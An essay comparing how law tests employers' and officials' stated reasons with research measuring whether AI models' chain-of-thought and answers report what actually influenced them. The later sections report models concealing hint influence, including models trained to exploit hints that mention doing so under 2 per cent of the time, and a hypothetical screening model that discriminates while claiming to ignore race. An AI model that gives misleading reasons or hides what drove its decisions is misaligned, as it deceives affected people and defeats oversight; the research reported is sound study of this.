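Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, told a radio station about his principal's memorandum on teachers' dress. He had also made obscene gestures to students. The school board cited both incidents when it declined to renew his contract, although the Constitution protected the call.

In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court devised the same-decision test. The employee must first show that protected conduct was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The employer then wins if it proves it would have made the same decision anyway. The Court did not want a weak teacher to become impossible to dismiss just because he had said something controversial.

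Twelve years later, the Court considered a similar problem under Title VII in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins, a successful manager at an accounting firm, was not made a partner. Some partners found her abrasive with staff, but one of them also advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. The Court held that once an employee showed that her sex played a motivating part in a decision, the employer was liable unless it proved that it would have made the same decision anyway. Price Waterhouse failed to prove this, and in 1990 a judge ordered the firm to make Hopkins a partner.

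Justice Brennan, writing for four members of the Court in Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins, said that sex played a motivating part in a decision if the employer, answering truthfully at the time, would have listed the employee's being a woman among its reasons. This definition works for an employer who lies about his reasons, but it works badly for a manager who rationalizes, because he would sincerely mention experience and leave out race. Linda Hamilton Krieger argued in 1995 that discrimination law wrongly assumes employers know their own motives. Some appeals courts make the problem worse by holding that a reason is not a pretext if the employer honestly believed it. That rule protects employers who make honest mistakes about an employee's record, but it can also protect an employer who is honestly mistaken about his own motives.

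Congress changed the rule in 1991. Under the amended Title VII, an employer breaks the law if race was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it has still broken the law, but the court can't award damages or order it to hire the person. The court can still declare that the employer broke the law, forbid some future conduct and award legal fees.

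If the manager rejected the applicant for both her race and her limited experience, and neither would have been enough alone, the firm would be fully liable. If her limited experience alone would have been enough for rejection, the firm would still have broken the law, but she would not get the job or compensation for losing it. This is close to the moral verdict on the three-year minimum, that she has a complaint even though she wouldn't have got the interview. Critics can fairly ask how many people will sue for a declaration that the firm broke the law.

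The outcome is less certain if her inexperience would have been enough but played no part in his decision. Brennan wrote that an employer could not defend itself with a good reason that had not motivated it at the time. The Court took a similar view in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), in which a newspaper learned after firing an employee that she had copied confidential documents. The newspaper could not have fired her for something it didn't know, so it was still liable for age discrimination, though for less money. The test in the 1991 amendment is only what the employer would have done without the forbidden factor, so our firm has a good argument for limiting what it owes.

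The "motivating factor" rule doesn't apply to age discrimination claims or Title VII retaliation claims. For these, the Court requires proof that the employer would not have acted as it did without the forbidden reason. An employer with two sufficient reasons can avoid liability because it would have acted the same way without the forbidden one. Neither of two sufficient causes counts as an operative factor for the same reason.

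### Should courts keep the three steps?

The Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) concerned the first of the three steps. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, applied for a management post that went to a lesbian, then lost her own post to a gay man. The lower courts dismissed her case because she had not produced extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against a majority. The Court unanimously held that she did not need this extra evidence, because Title VII protects "any individual" on the same terms.

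Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed but criticized the three steps themselves. He wrote that they have no basis in the words of Title VII and that the Court designed them for trials before a judge. Most courts now use them earlier, at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether there is anything for a jury to try. An employee should only have to show a genuine dispute about the facts at that stage, but the third step, as worded, requires the employee to prove that the employer's reason was a pretext.

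Thomas's other main objection is about mixed motives. The third step requires an employee to show that the employer's reasons "were not its true reasons". Under the 1991 amendment, though, she can win even if the stated reason was one of the real ones. This objection seems right. If the manager cared about both race and experience, "pretext" is the wrong word for the reason he wrote down, and a judge who insists on proof of pretext could throw out a good case. A lawyer in Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* answers that the steps work for some kinds of evidence, and that the justices could just tell lower courts to follow the ordinary standard for summary judgment.

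The Court has not decided whether the three steps apply at summary judgment. It assumed in *Ames* that they do, then declined to hear two challenges, *Huber v. Westar Foods* in December 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Huber v. Westar Foods, Inc*) and *Licinio v. New York* in January 2026. No justice publicly dissented in *Licinio* (Employment Law Worldview, 2026). Barnes & Thornburg describe another petition, in which William Shelton asks whether employees must disprove the employer's reason at all when the statute allows for several.

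Lower courts have meanwhile begun to loosen the third step. Bloomberg Government's *Top Workplace Discrimination Cases for Lawyers to Track in 2026* reports that two federal appeals courts have cited the justices in doing so. According to the National Law Review, a third held in December 2025 that a judge had wrongly merged the pretext question with the broader question of whether all the circumstantial evidence together would let a jury infer discrimination. The Employer Handbook's *Two Judges Just Volunteered to Kill a 50-Year-Old Discrimination Standard* (2026) describes an appeal in which the court kept the three steps, though two of its three judges said they would welcome a case in which to abandon them. Even if the steps were abandoned, courts would still have to decide whether an employer acted because of race, but they would have more ways to decide it than disproving the employer's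 stated reason.

### A reason someone made up

In March 2018, Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question because it needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But documents from the lawsuit that followed showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to ask for it. The Justice Department at first declined, and made its request only after Ross had spoken to the Attorney General.

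In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The Court started from the usual rule that courts examine the reason an agency put on record and don't reject it just because the agency may have had others. Chief Justice Roberts found that the decision was reasonable on the evidence before Ross. But he also found that Ross's stated reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, was "contrived", because it did not match what the documents showed about how Ross had decided. Agencies have to give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and Roberts thought that accepting invented ones would defeat that purpose. The Court sent the matter back to the agency, and the government dropped the question.

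Ross lost because the reason he gave was false, and the Court never decided what his real reason was. He could perhaps have added the question lawfully by giving a true reason. The rule for employers is different, because they can lie about their reason and still win if the real one was lawful.

Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now search officials' emails for hidden motives. The rule may also lead officials to put less in writing. Both risks are real, but the Court limited them by requiring strong evidence before it would look beyond the administrative record, and few agencies leave as much evidence as Ross's did.

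The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025, President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, whom the law allows him to remove only "for cause". He cited an accusation that, before she took office, she had claimed two homes as her principal residence on mortgage documents. Cook denied wrongdoing. According to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), she called the accusation "a manufactured pretext" for removing someone who would not give in to political pressure over interest rates.

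Before the ruling, Executive Functions' *Presidential Pretext and the Supreme Court* described the Court as choosing between interpreting "cause" in the abstract and taking account of the evident pretext. At the hearing, Justice Kavanaugh worried that officials would look for "something, anything" against a governor they wanted to remove, as quoted by Just Security.

On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled for Cook by five votes to four, on the narrower ground that the President had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to answer before he dismissed her. She could therefore stay in office while her case continued. The majority did not decide whether she had done anything wrong or whether the accusation was a pretext.

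Roberts repeated a line from the census case, that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He held that "cause" must meet a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise, he wrote, any past misstep could provide a ready pretext. This demanding standard leaves fewer usable excuses, and a court can apply most of it without finding out what the President was thinking. But it doesn't settle what happens if an official finds a serious, relevant offence and acts on it only because he dislikes how the governor votes.

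Thomas, in dissent, would have presumed the President's stated reasons valid and the facts behind them true. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) adds that Justices Alito and Barrett mainly objected to the Court deciding so many hard questions so early.

Our manager works for a private firm, so only the employment rule would govern him. But applying each of the four rules to the version with the three-year minimum would give quite different results for him.

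| Rule | What the court judges | Result for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| *Chenery* | The reason he recorded when he acted | He wins if he recorded the minimum and loses if he left the form blank |
| *Whren* | The facts he knew when he acted | He loses, but would have won if he had read her work history first |
| Title VII | The reason he acted on | He loses, though the firm may owe her little |
| *Department of Commerce* | Whether he made up the reason he gave | He loses if the evidence is strong, without any finding about race |

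### What must people be told about an automated decision?

All these rules apply after someone challenges a decision. Other laws require decision-makers to explain themselves in advance, and some cover decisions that a computer system makes or influences.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision about them on a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. The decision must significantly affect them, and they must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization has to explain clearly the system's role and "the main elements of the decision".

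Under the original Act, the chapter containing the article applies from 2 August 2026. But a 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Since the right exists only where a system counts as high-risk, an employer could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

Article 86 does not expressly require the true reason. An invented explanation would presumably not comply, since it would not describe the main elements of the decision actually made. But an employer might try to comply by saying that the software scored applicants on experience, skills and education, and that a manager reviewed the scores. That explanation could be true and still not tell the applicant what counted against her.

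EU data protection law already requires more when a decision is fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to telling her which factors determined it.

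American law is strictest about stated reasons in credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons and does not let a lender say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a reason that would have justified the refusal but did not affect it does not comply. If the real reason was the age of a car, the lender must disclose that even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

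The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 saying that lenders who use complex algorithms are not exempt from the duty to give accurate reasons. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on such guidance.

Even for a simple scoring system, it isn't always obvious which reason is the principal one. The commentary accepts more than one method of choosing. A lender may look for the factor on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

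| Points for | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 32 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 5 points short on income and 10 on credit history, so her short history is the principal reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points short on income and 12 on history, so the principal reason is her income. Both factors lowered her score, and a careful lender would mention both. The law rules out reasons that had no effect, but it leaves the lender some choice among those that did.

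American employers have no general duty to tell a rejected applicant why they rejected her. If they relied on a background report from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires them to give her a copy and tell her which agency supplied it, so that she can correct mistakes. They still don't have to say what in the report counted against her.

Suppose a lender has a language model decide on loan applications and write a one-line reason for each refusal. If the model writes "insufficient income", Regulation B would require the lender to know that income had counted against the applicant before repeating that reason in a letter. The model's statement would not be enough, so the lender would need evidence about how the model reached its decision.

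## How often do AI systems' stated reasons leave out what moved them?

To test AI systems' explanations, researchers add a likely influence to a question, check that the model's answer changed, and then look for any mention of that influence in what the model wrote. A lender can test whether income counted against an applicant in much the same way, by changing her income on the form and seeing whether the language model's decision changes.

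A model can produce three different statements about one decision. The first is its chain of thought, the text it writes as its reasoning before it answers. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. The people affected by a decision may never see this text. The second is the explanation in the answer itself, such as "not enough experience". The third is the model's reply if someone later asks why it made the decision. In the hiring case, the chain of thought could mention the applicant's race, the rejection could mention only her experience, and the later reply could mention her salary.

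Researchers call a statement faithful to the degree that it reports the factors that produced the output. They have mostly measured this in the chain of thought.

### The hint test

The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
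3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of its explanations in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions both with and without a hint. It switches to the hinted answer on 300 of them, and 90 of those 300 explanations mention the hint. The raw rate of mentioning the hint is 90/300, or 30 per cent.

Some of those switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because a model can give different answers when asked the same question again. Researchers can estimate how many by asking each question twice without a hint and counting how often the second answer is the one the hint would have named. If this happens 60 times, the hint caused about 240 of the 300 switches. In the other 60, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint leaves out nothing that mattered. If all 90 mentions fall among the 240, the corrected rate is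 90/240, or 37.5 per cent.

The corrected rate can be no higher than 37.5 per cent. If the model mentions the hint at the same rate in both groups, 72 of the 90 mentions fall among the 240, and the corrected rate is 30 per cent again. The rate is lowest if the model mentions the hint in all 60 of the chance switches, which leaves 30 mentions among the 240, or 12.5 per cent. The control run shows roughly how many switches happened by chance but not which ones, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12.5 to 37.5 per cent.

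The test also misses every case where the hint supports an answer the model would have given anyway, which is another instance of the problem of two sufficient causes.

### From GPT-3.5 to the first reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36 per cent. In their chains of thought, the models argued in detail for the wrong answers and never mentioned the ordering.

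Those models wrote out their reasoning only when a prompt asked for it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which later studies use as a baseline. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young also reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models in training for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

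Although these rates are low, reasoning models seem to do better than earlier models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tried seven kinds of hint and found that reasoning models described the hints' influence much more reliably than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other non-reasoning models they tested. They warn that their tasks were artificial and that describing a hint's influence is only one aspect of faithfulness.

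Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The contradiction suggests that something other than the sizes of X and Y influenced the answers, perhaps a tendency to say yes.

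### Twelve models and two ways of counting

Young's study is much larger than the earlier ones. He tested twelve open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions from two standard examinations for AI models. The main results cover five hints, each of which named the same wrong answer to a given question:

- **Sycophancy:** a Stanford professor believes this is the answer.
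- **Consistency:** the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation.
- **Metadata:** tags attached to the question list this as the answer.
- **Grader:** the automatic grading system expects this answer.
- **Unethical:** someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key.

The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each chain of thought and decide whether the answer depended on the hint. By its count, 69.7 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, acknowledged the hint in 56.3 and 81.0 per cent of cases respectively.

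DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. The two scores are not directly comparable, so they do not show that the model had become twice as honest. Young's hints were more explicit, the version of the model may have changed, and the two studies judged the texts by different standards. Young also counted every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint, without correcting for chance. He turned off the models' randomness, which should reduce chance switches, but any extra sentence in a prompt might still change a close decision.

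The standard for judging the texts makes a large difference. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young showed that a second method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent for the same chains of thought. This method first searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counts any match as an acknowledgement. If it finds none, a panel of three language models decides.

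| Hint | Switches | Phrase search, then panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

The methods' results differ most on the professor. In 883 cases the first method found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened only twice. For example, a chain of thought might begin, "The professor says C, but I should work it out myself," and then argue for C from the chemistry. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor. A judge asked whether the answer depended on him could reasonably say no, because the text presents the answer as depending on the chemistry.

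Young measures the disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two methods agree with how often they would agree by chance. For the professor hint they agree in 56.5 per cent of cases. But since the first method says "acknowledged" 97.3 per cent of the time and the second 53.9 per cent, two unrelated methods with those habits would agree in about 53.7 per cent:

0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537

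κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the two methods hardly agree about this hint.

The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the phrase search and panel, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment, with 68.3 per cent. (In *Lie to Me*, Young says that relative rankings stay stable across the two methods, which is hard to square with this.)

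Young doesn't claim that either method is correct. The phrase search might be enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present. But the stricter standard is better if we want to know whether a model gave its actual reason, because a text can mention an influence and still deny that it made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did this when the interviewer asked about position. However, the stricter judge is also a language model, and Young checked it against the other method rather than against human readers.

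The wording of the hints may matter as much as the method. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report that Chen and colleagues found models less faithful when a hint seemed to come from an illicit source. In Young's results, however, models acknowledged the stolen-answer hint more often than any other, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Young's version of this hint openly told the model to use the information, which might have made it easier to mention.

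### What reaches the user

A rejected applicant would normally see the model's answer but not its chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the answer and the chain of thought separately for words connected with that hint.

| Where the words appear | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 5,820 | 55.4 |
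| Both | 3,402 | 32.4 |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8 |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5 |

About two-thirds of the answers contained no word connected with the hint, though in most of those cases the chain of thought did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme model. It followed a hint 819 times, and none of its answers contained such a word, although 93 per cent of its chains of thought did. Qwen3.5-27B used such a word in its chain of thought but not in its answer in only 19.6 per cent of cases.

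The crude keyword search probably exaggerates how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Its keywords include "consistent" for the consistency hint and "evaluation" for the grader hint. A model working through a physics problem could easily write that a result is "consistent with" a law without referring to any earlier conversation. False matches like this are more likely in a chain of thought thousands of words long than in a short answer, so they would widen the gap between the two acknowledgement rates.

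Young suggests in *Lie to Me* that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint in their answers, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that gives little more than a letter leaves out every reason, including the hint. To show suppression, researchers would have to ask for an explanation and find that it included the other considerations from the chain of thought but left out the hint.

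The professor's opinion again gives an odd result. Models mention it in both places in 58.8 per cent of cases, the highest rate of the five hints in the earlier table, yet Claude Sonnet 4 found that barely half of the chains of thought treated it as a reason. Both results could be right, because a model may report what the professor thinks while presenting its answer as its own conclusion.

### Hints that point to the right answer

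Most hint tests use hints that point to wrong answers, since a model that already has the right answer can't switch to it. Cornish and Rogers tested correct hints too. They gave 445 logic puzzles about the order of birds, golfers or other items in a row to DeepSeek-R1, and added a note, supposedly from a developer, that the correct answer was (A). The note was true for 146 puzzles and false for the other 299.

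The model mentioned the harmful hint in 283 of 299 cases (94.6 per cent) and the helpful one in 2 of 146 (1.4 per cent). The pattern was the same for a weaker hint, in which the user said they thought the answer was (A). The model mentioned that hint in 89 cases when it was harmful and in 6 when it was helpful.

We can't compare these percentages with Young's, because Cornish and Rogers counted every answer, not only the ones that changed. DeepSeek-R1 got all but one of the puzzles right without a hint. The strong hint misled it into answering (A) 31 times, and it acknowledged the hint in 30 of those cases, a rate of 97 per cent by the usual hint test.

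The model may also have had nothing to report about a helpful hint. If it solved the puzzle, got (A), and would have got (A) without the note, the note wasn't a factor in its answer. Cornish and Rogers instead look for an influence on how often the model rechecked its work. Among the puzzles whose answer was (A), it rechecked 62.3 per cent without a hint and 45.2 per cent with the helpful developer's note. That is a drop of 25 puzzles, from 91 to 66, whereas the model mentioned the note in only two.

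This is good evidence that the note had some effect the chain of thought didn't report. The note affected how carefully the model checked its answer, not which answer it gave. A hiring manager who hears a colleague praise an applicant and then reads her file less carefully has been influenced, even if he would have interviewed her anyway, but it would be too strong to say that he gave a false reason for the interview. Cornish and Rogers also identified rechecking by phrases in the text such as "double-check", so they can't rule out that only the model's wording changed.

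### Must a faithful explanation mention the hint?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test sets the wrong standard, because a chain of thought can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. Calling it unfaithful assumes that everything going on inside a model could be written out as a series of steps. For example, a model might consider C first because of a professor's opinion, then find an argument for C that really does produce the answer. The text would be incomplete, but the argument in it would not be made up. Frank's explanation for hiring Arno was incomplete in the same way, because it left out his bias.

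Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not describe every internal computation, but they require a faithful one to include all the causally important factors. A hint that flips the answer surely counts as one. They also note that even modest unfaithfulness can be dangerous in medicine or law. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't tell us how often the steps in an incomplete chain of thought helped produce the answer.

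The safest conclusion from the hint test is that a model's stated reasons often leave out something that changed its answer. Those reasons may still have helped produce the answer. Either way, the omission is serious for a rejected applicant, because the missing factor may be what she is entitled to complain about.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, makes a more practical objection. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that we can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But developers may need only enough information to notice dangerous behaviour, and METR's experiments suggest that a chain of thought might contain it. METR proposes treating the text less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad, which a model uses when a task requires it to plan or remember intermediate results.

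On this view, a model's written reasoning should be most informative on tasks the model can't do without it. A model hardly needs a scratchpad to copy a letter when a multiple-choice question comes with the answer supplied. Résumé screening may be similar, since a model could react to a name at once, without any intermediate steps that it needs to write down.

Researchers can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* instead compared similar cases without intervening on the reasoning, a method that a forum post called *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes as observational. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. If a step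 said that a box held two apples, they might change the two to a seven. The model could then ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error more often on tasks it found harder:

| Task | Correct without tampering (%) | Followed the error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Examination questions | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9 | 40.9 |

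The kinds of error also differed, since only the mathematics problems had altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore tried altered numbers on hard arithmetic, and the model followed 64.5 per cent of them. Sentences inserted into the school mathematics problems to mislead the model did so only 6.5 per cent of the time. Difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of error. The 40.9 per cent may be too high, because human readers judged that the model had ignored the error in 40 per cent of one group of these cases, but Jia and Mu find that this doesn't reverse the trend.

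Their results support METR's view that a model relies on its text more when it needs to. They are weaker evidence that the text doesn't affect the answer on easy tasks. A model that detects a wrong number, or recalculates from the question, may still have used its own correct steps when nobody altered them. The models were also small, and one trained on a larger reasoning model's output followed errors less often in general.

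Jia and Mu test only whether the text influences the answer, not whether it reports what influenced the answer. For example, a manager could write "not enough experience" in his notes only because of an applicant's race, then read the notes an hour later and reject her because of them. The notes would have caused the rejection, but they wouldn't mention her race.

### Asking the model afterwards

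Customers often ask for a reason after getting a decision. The model must then explain, in a new text, something it has already done. The hint test, as Young and the others run it, doesn't examine such replies.

Barez and colleagues describe an example from Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined two methods. One worked roughly like a table of remembered sums, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and the other calculated. When someone asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, and didn't mention the remembered sums.

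The reply resembles the plausible guesses that Nisbett and Wilson thought people make about themselves. Textbooks often explain addition by carrying the one, so a model trained on human writing could give that explanation for any addition. But this is a single case, which is too little to infer a general rate from. Tracing a model's internal steps takes a great deal of work, and researchers have to repeat it for each new example.

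We also can't assume that a model's later explanation will match its earlier chain of thought. A model that can still see its chain of thought when asked "why?" can repeat it, omissions included. If it has only the decision, it has to reconstruct a reason, as the people holding swapped photographs did.

### Training models to give better reasons

If researchers can measure how often explanations leave out a hint, they can also reward models for mentioning it. But rewarding every mention could teach a model to cite the professor's hint whether or not it had influenced the answer.

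Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, avoid this by rewarding explanations that allow correct predictions. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought and predicts how the first model would answer without the hint. A chain of thought that says the professor made the difference helps the simulator if he did and misleads it if he didn't. When the chain of thought fails this test, the first model rewrites it to say plainly that the hint mattered, and training then favours the new text over the old.

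They score the result by taking the square root of the product of two rates: how often the simulator detects the hint's influence when it is present, and how often it correctly finds none when it is absent. To use invented figures, a simulator that detects influence in 40 per cent of the influenced answers and correctly finds none in 90 per cent of the others scores √(0.4 × 0.9), or 60 per cent. If training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and the second stays the same, the score rises to 90 per cent. A model that always attributed its answer to the professor would score zero, because the simulator would never correctly find that the hint had no influence.

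Training raised scores on hint tests by as much as 35 points in experiments with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. Telling the models how the test worked, or having them reason for longer, raised scores less. The researchers kept six kinds of hint out of training to check whether the models had merely memorized the others.

The gains were much smaller outside this setting. The simulator's accuracy at predicting answers to related questions with no planted hint rose by only about 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints *against* an answer, such as a professor thinking the answer isn't C. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have improved on both, so this one seems to have learned something narrower. A screening model trained this way might report that a recommendation helped one applicant but omit that a name counted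 against another.

This kind of training doesn't stop a model from relying on bad reasons. Hase and Potts say their method doesn't specify which evidence a model should use, and a trained model may defer to the professor as often as before.

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a broader approach that could also apply to what a model says about itself when asked. Developers usually reward a model's outputs one at a time. Pres and colleagues would score several together and penalize the model if its description of its behaviour didn't match what it did on a set of examples. Training can fix a mismatch by changing either the description or the behaviour.

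Suppose our screening model outputs "I ignore race" when explaining its decisions, but a test with paired résumés shows that it rejects applicants with names common among Black Americans more often. Developers could train it to report that race affects its decisions. Its explanations would then be more accurate, and applicants would have better grounds to complain, but it would go on discriminating. Developers could instead train it to treat the paired résumés alike, which would make "I ignore race" true of its future decisions, though not of its decision about the applicant it has already rejected.

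## How should an AI agent's action be judged when its stated reason did not move it?

An applicant rejected by a screening model will want to know whether the rejection wronged her and who should answer for it. When the manager rejected her, much depended on the reason he acted on, but a model may not act on reasons at all. Engineers call a system an AI agent if it can do things as well as produce text. Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency in a similarly undemanding way, as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. A system could have that capacity without any reasons of its own.

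### Does an AI agent act for reasons?

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, uses his distinction between reasons *why* and reasons *for which* to analyse what robots do. A robot's programming is the structuring cause of what it does, and something in its surroundings is the triggering cause. To act for a reason, the robot would also have to regard some consideration as favouring its action.

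Training may have made our screening model respond to names, and the name on this applicant's file may have triggered that response. That would explain the rejection without showing that the model treated her race as a reason to reject her. Sandis thinks the difference between a cause and a reason matters because, if machines are going to make important decisions for us, they should make them for reasons.

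On Davidson's theory, the model would need a belief and a pro attitude that together caused its decision in the right way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some language agents, which are programs built around a language model, have states like these. In a simulated town called Smallville, for example, each agent has a plan for the day and can revise it as things happen. The program specifies how the language model uses the agent's beliefs, desires and plans to determine what the agent does. If anything that plays the role of a belief is a belief, a stored sentence could be one. Our screening model only reads a file and writes a decision, so anyone who thinks it has beliefs must look for them in its internal workings or infer them from its behaviour.

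*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied agents that move around simple grid worlds described in text. It estimated their beliefs from their reports and internal activity, and the value they placed on each action from their choices. Agents reported less uncertainty as they approached a decision, but changes in particular beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in the action they preferred. Some failures seemed to occur because an agent had the information it needed but didn't turn it into the right action. The agents may still have had beliefs, since people also fail to act on what they know. But finding the belief "she has five years' experience" inside a screening model wouldn't show that the belief had affected its decision.

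In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that reasons guide language models at all. He compares a model to a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because we interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the program selects one. Selecting at random makes the output vary, but Keshet argues that this isn't choice. He says the same of reasoning models, which may generate several answers and keep the most common one without weighing them as competing reasons.

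Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but his description of how models produce text doesn't settle whether they have reasons. A full description of the manager's neurons would leave out reasons too, and we wouldn't conclude that he had none. Keshet also says models learn to predict human text without using their own outputs in training. That fits the first stage of training, but developers then train reasoning models by rewarding some of their outputs over others.

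*Against Coercion* (2026) sets a much lower standard, which it takes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A system is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least some other situation, it would recognize a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. The paper claims that current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. Our screening model might well pass, for instance by accepting the applicant if her file showed that she had already done the same job for the firm. But passing would show only that the model can respond to such reasons, not that it did so when it judged her file. Similarly, the manager may usually respond to good reasons and still reject one applicant for her race.

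Stout lets us ask this question without first proving that the model has beliefs. In his thesis, he calls an agent "essentially a teleological machine", meaning a causal process that adapts its results to whatever is objectively rational. To test a screening model for this, we should vary the job as well as the applicant. If the firm drops its experience requirement, a model that responds to the reasons for rejecting people should stop rejecting them for inexperience. QwQ-32B did badly by this standard when it changed its decision about a candidate who spoke fluent Spanish, although the job didn't require a second language.

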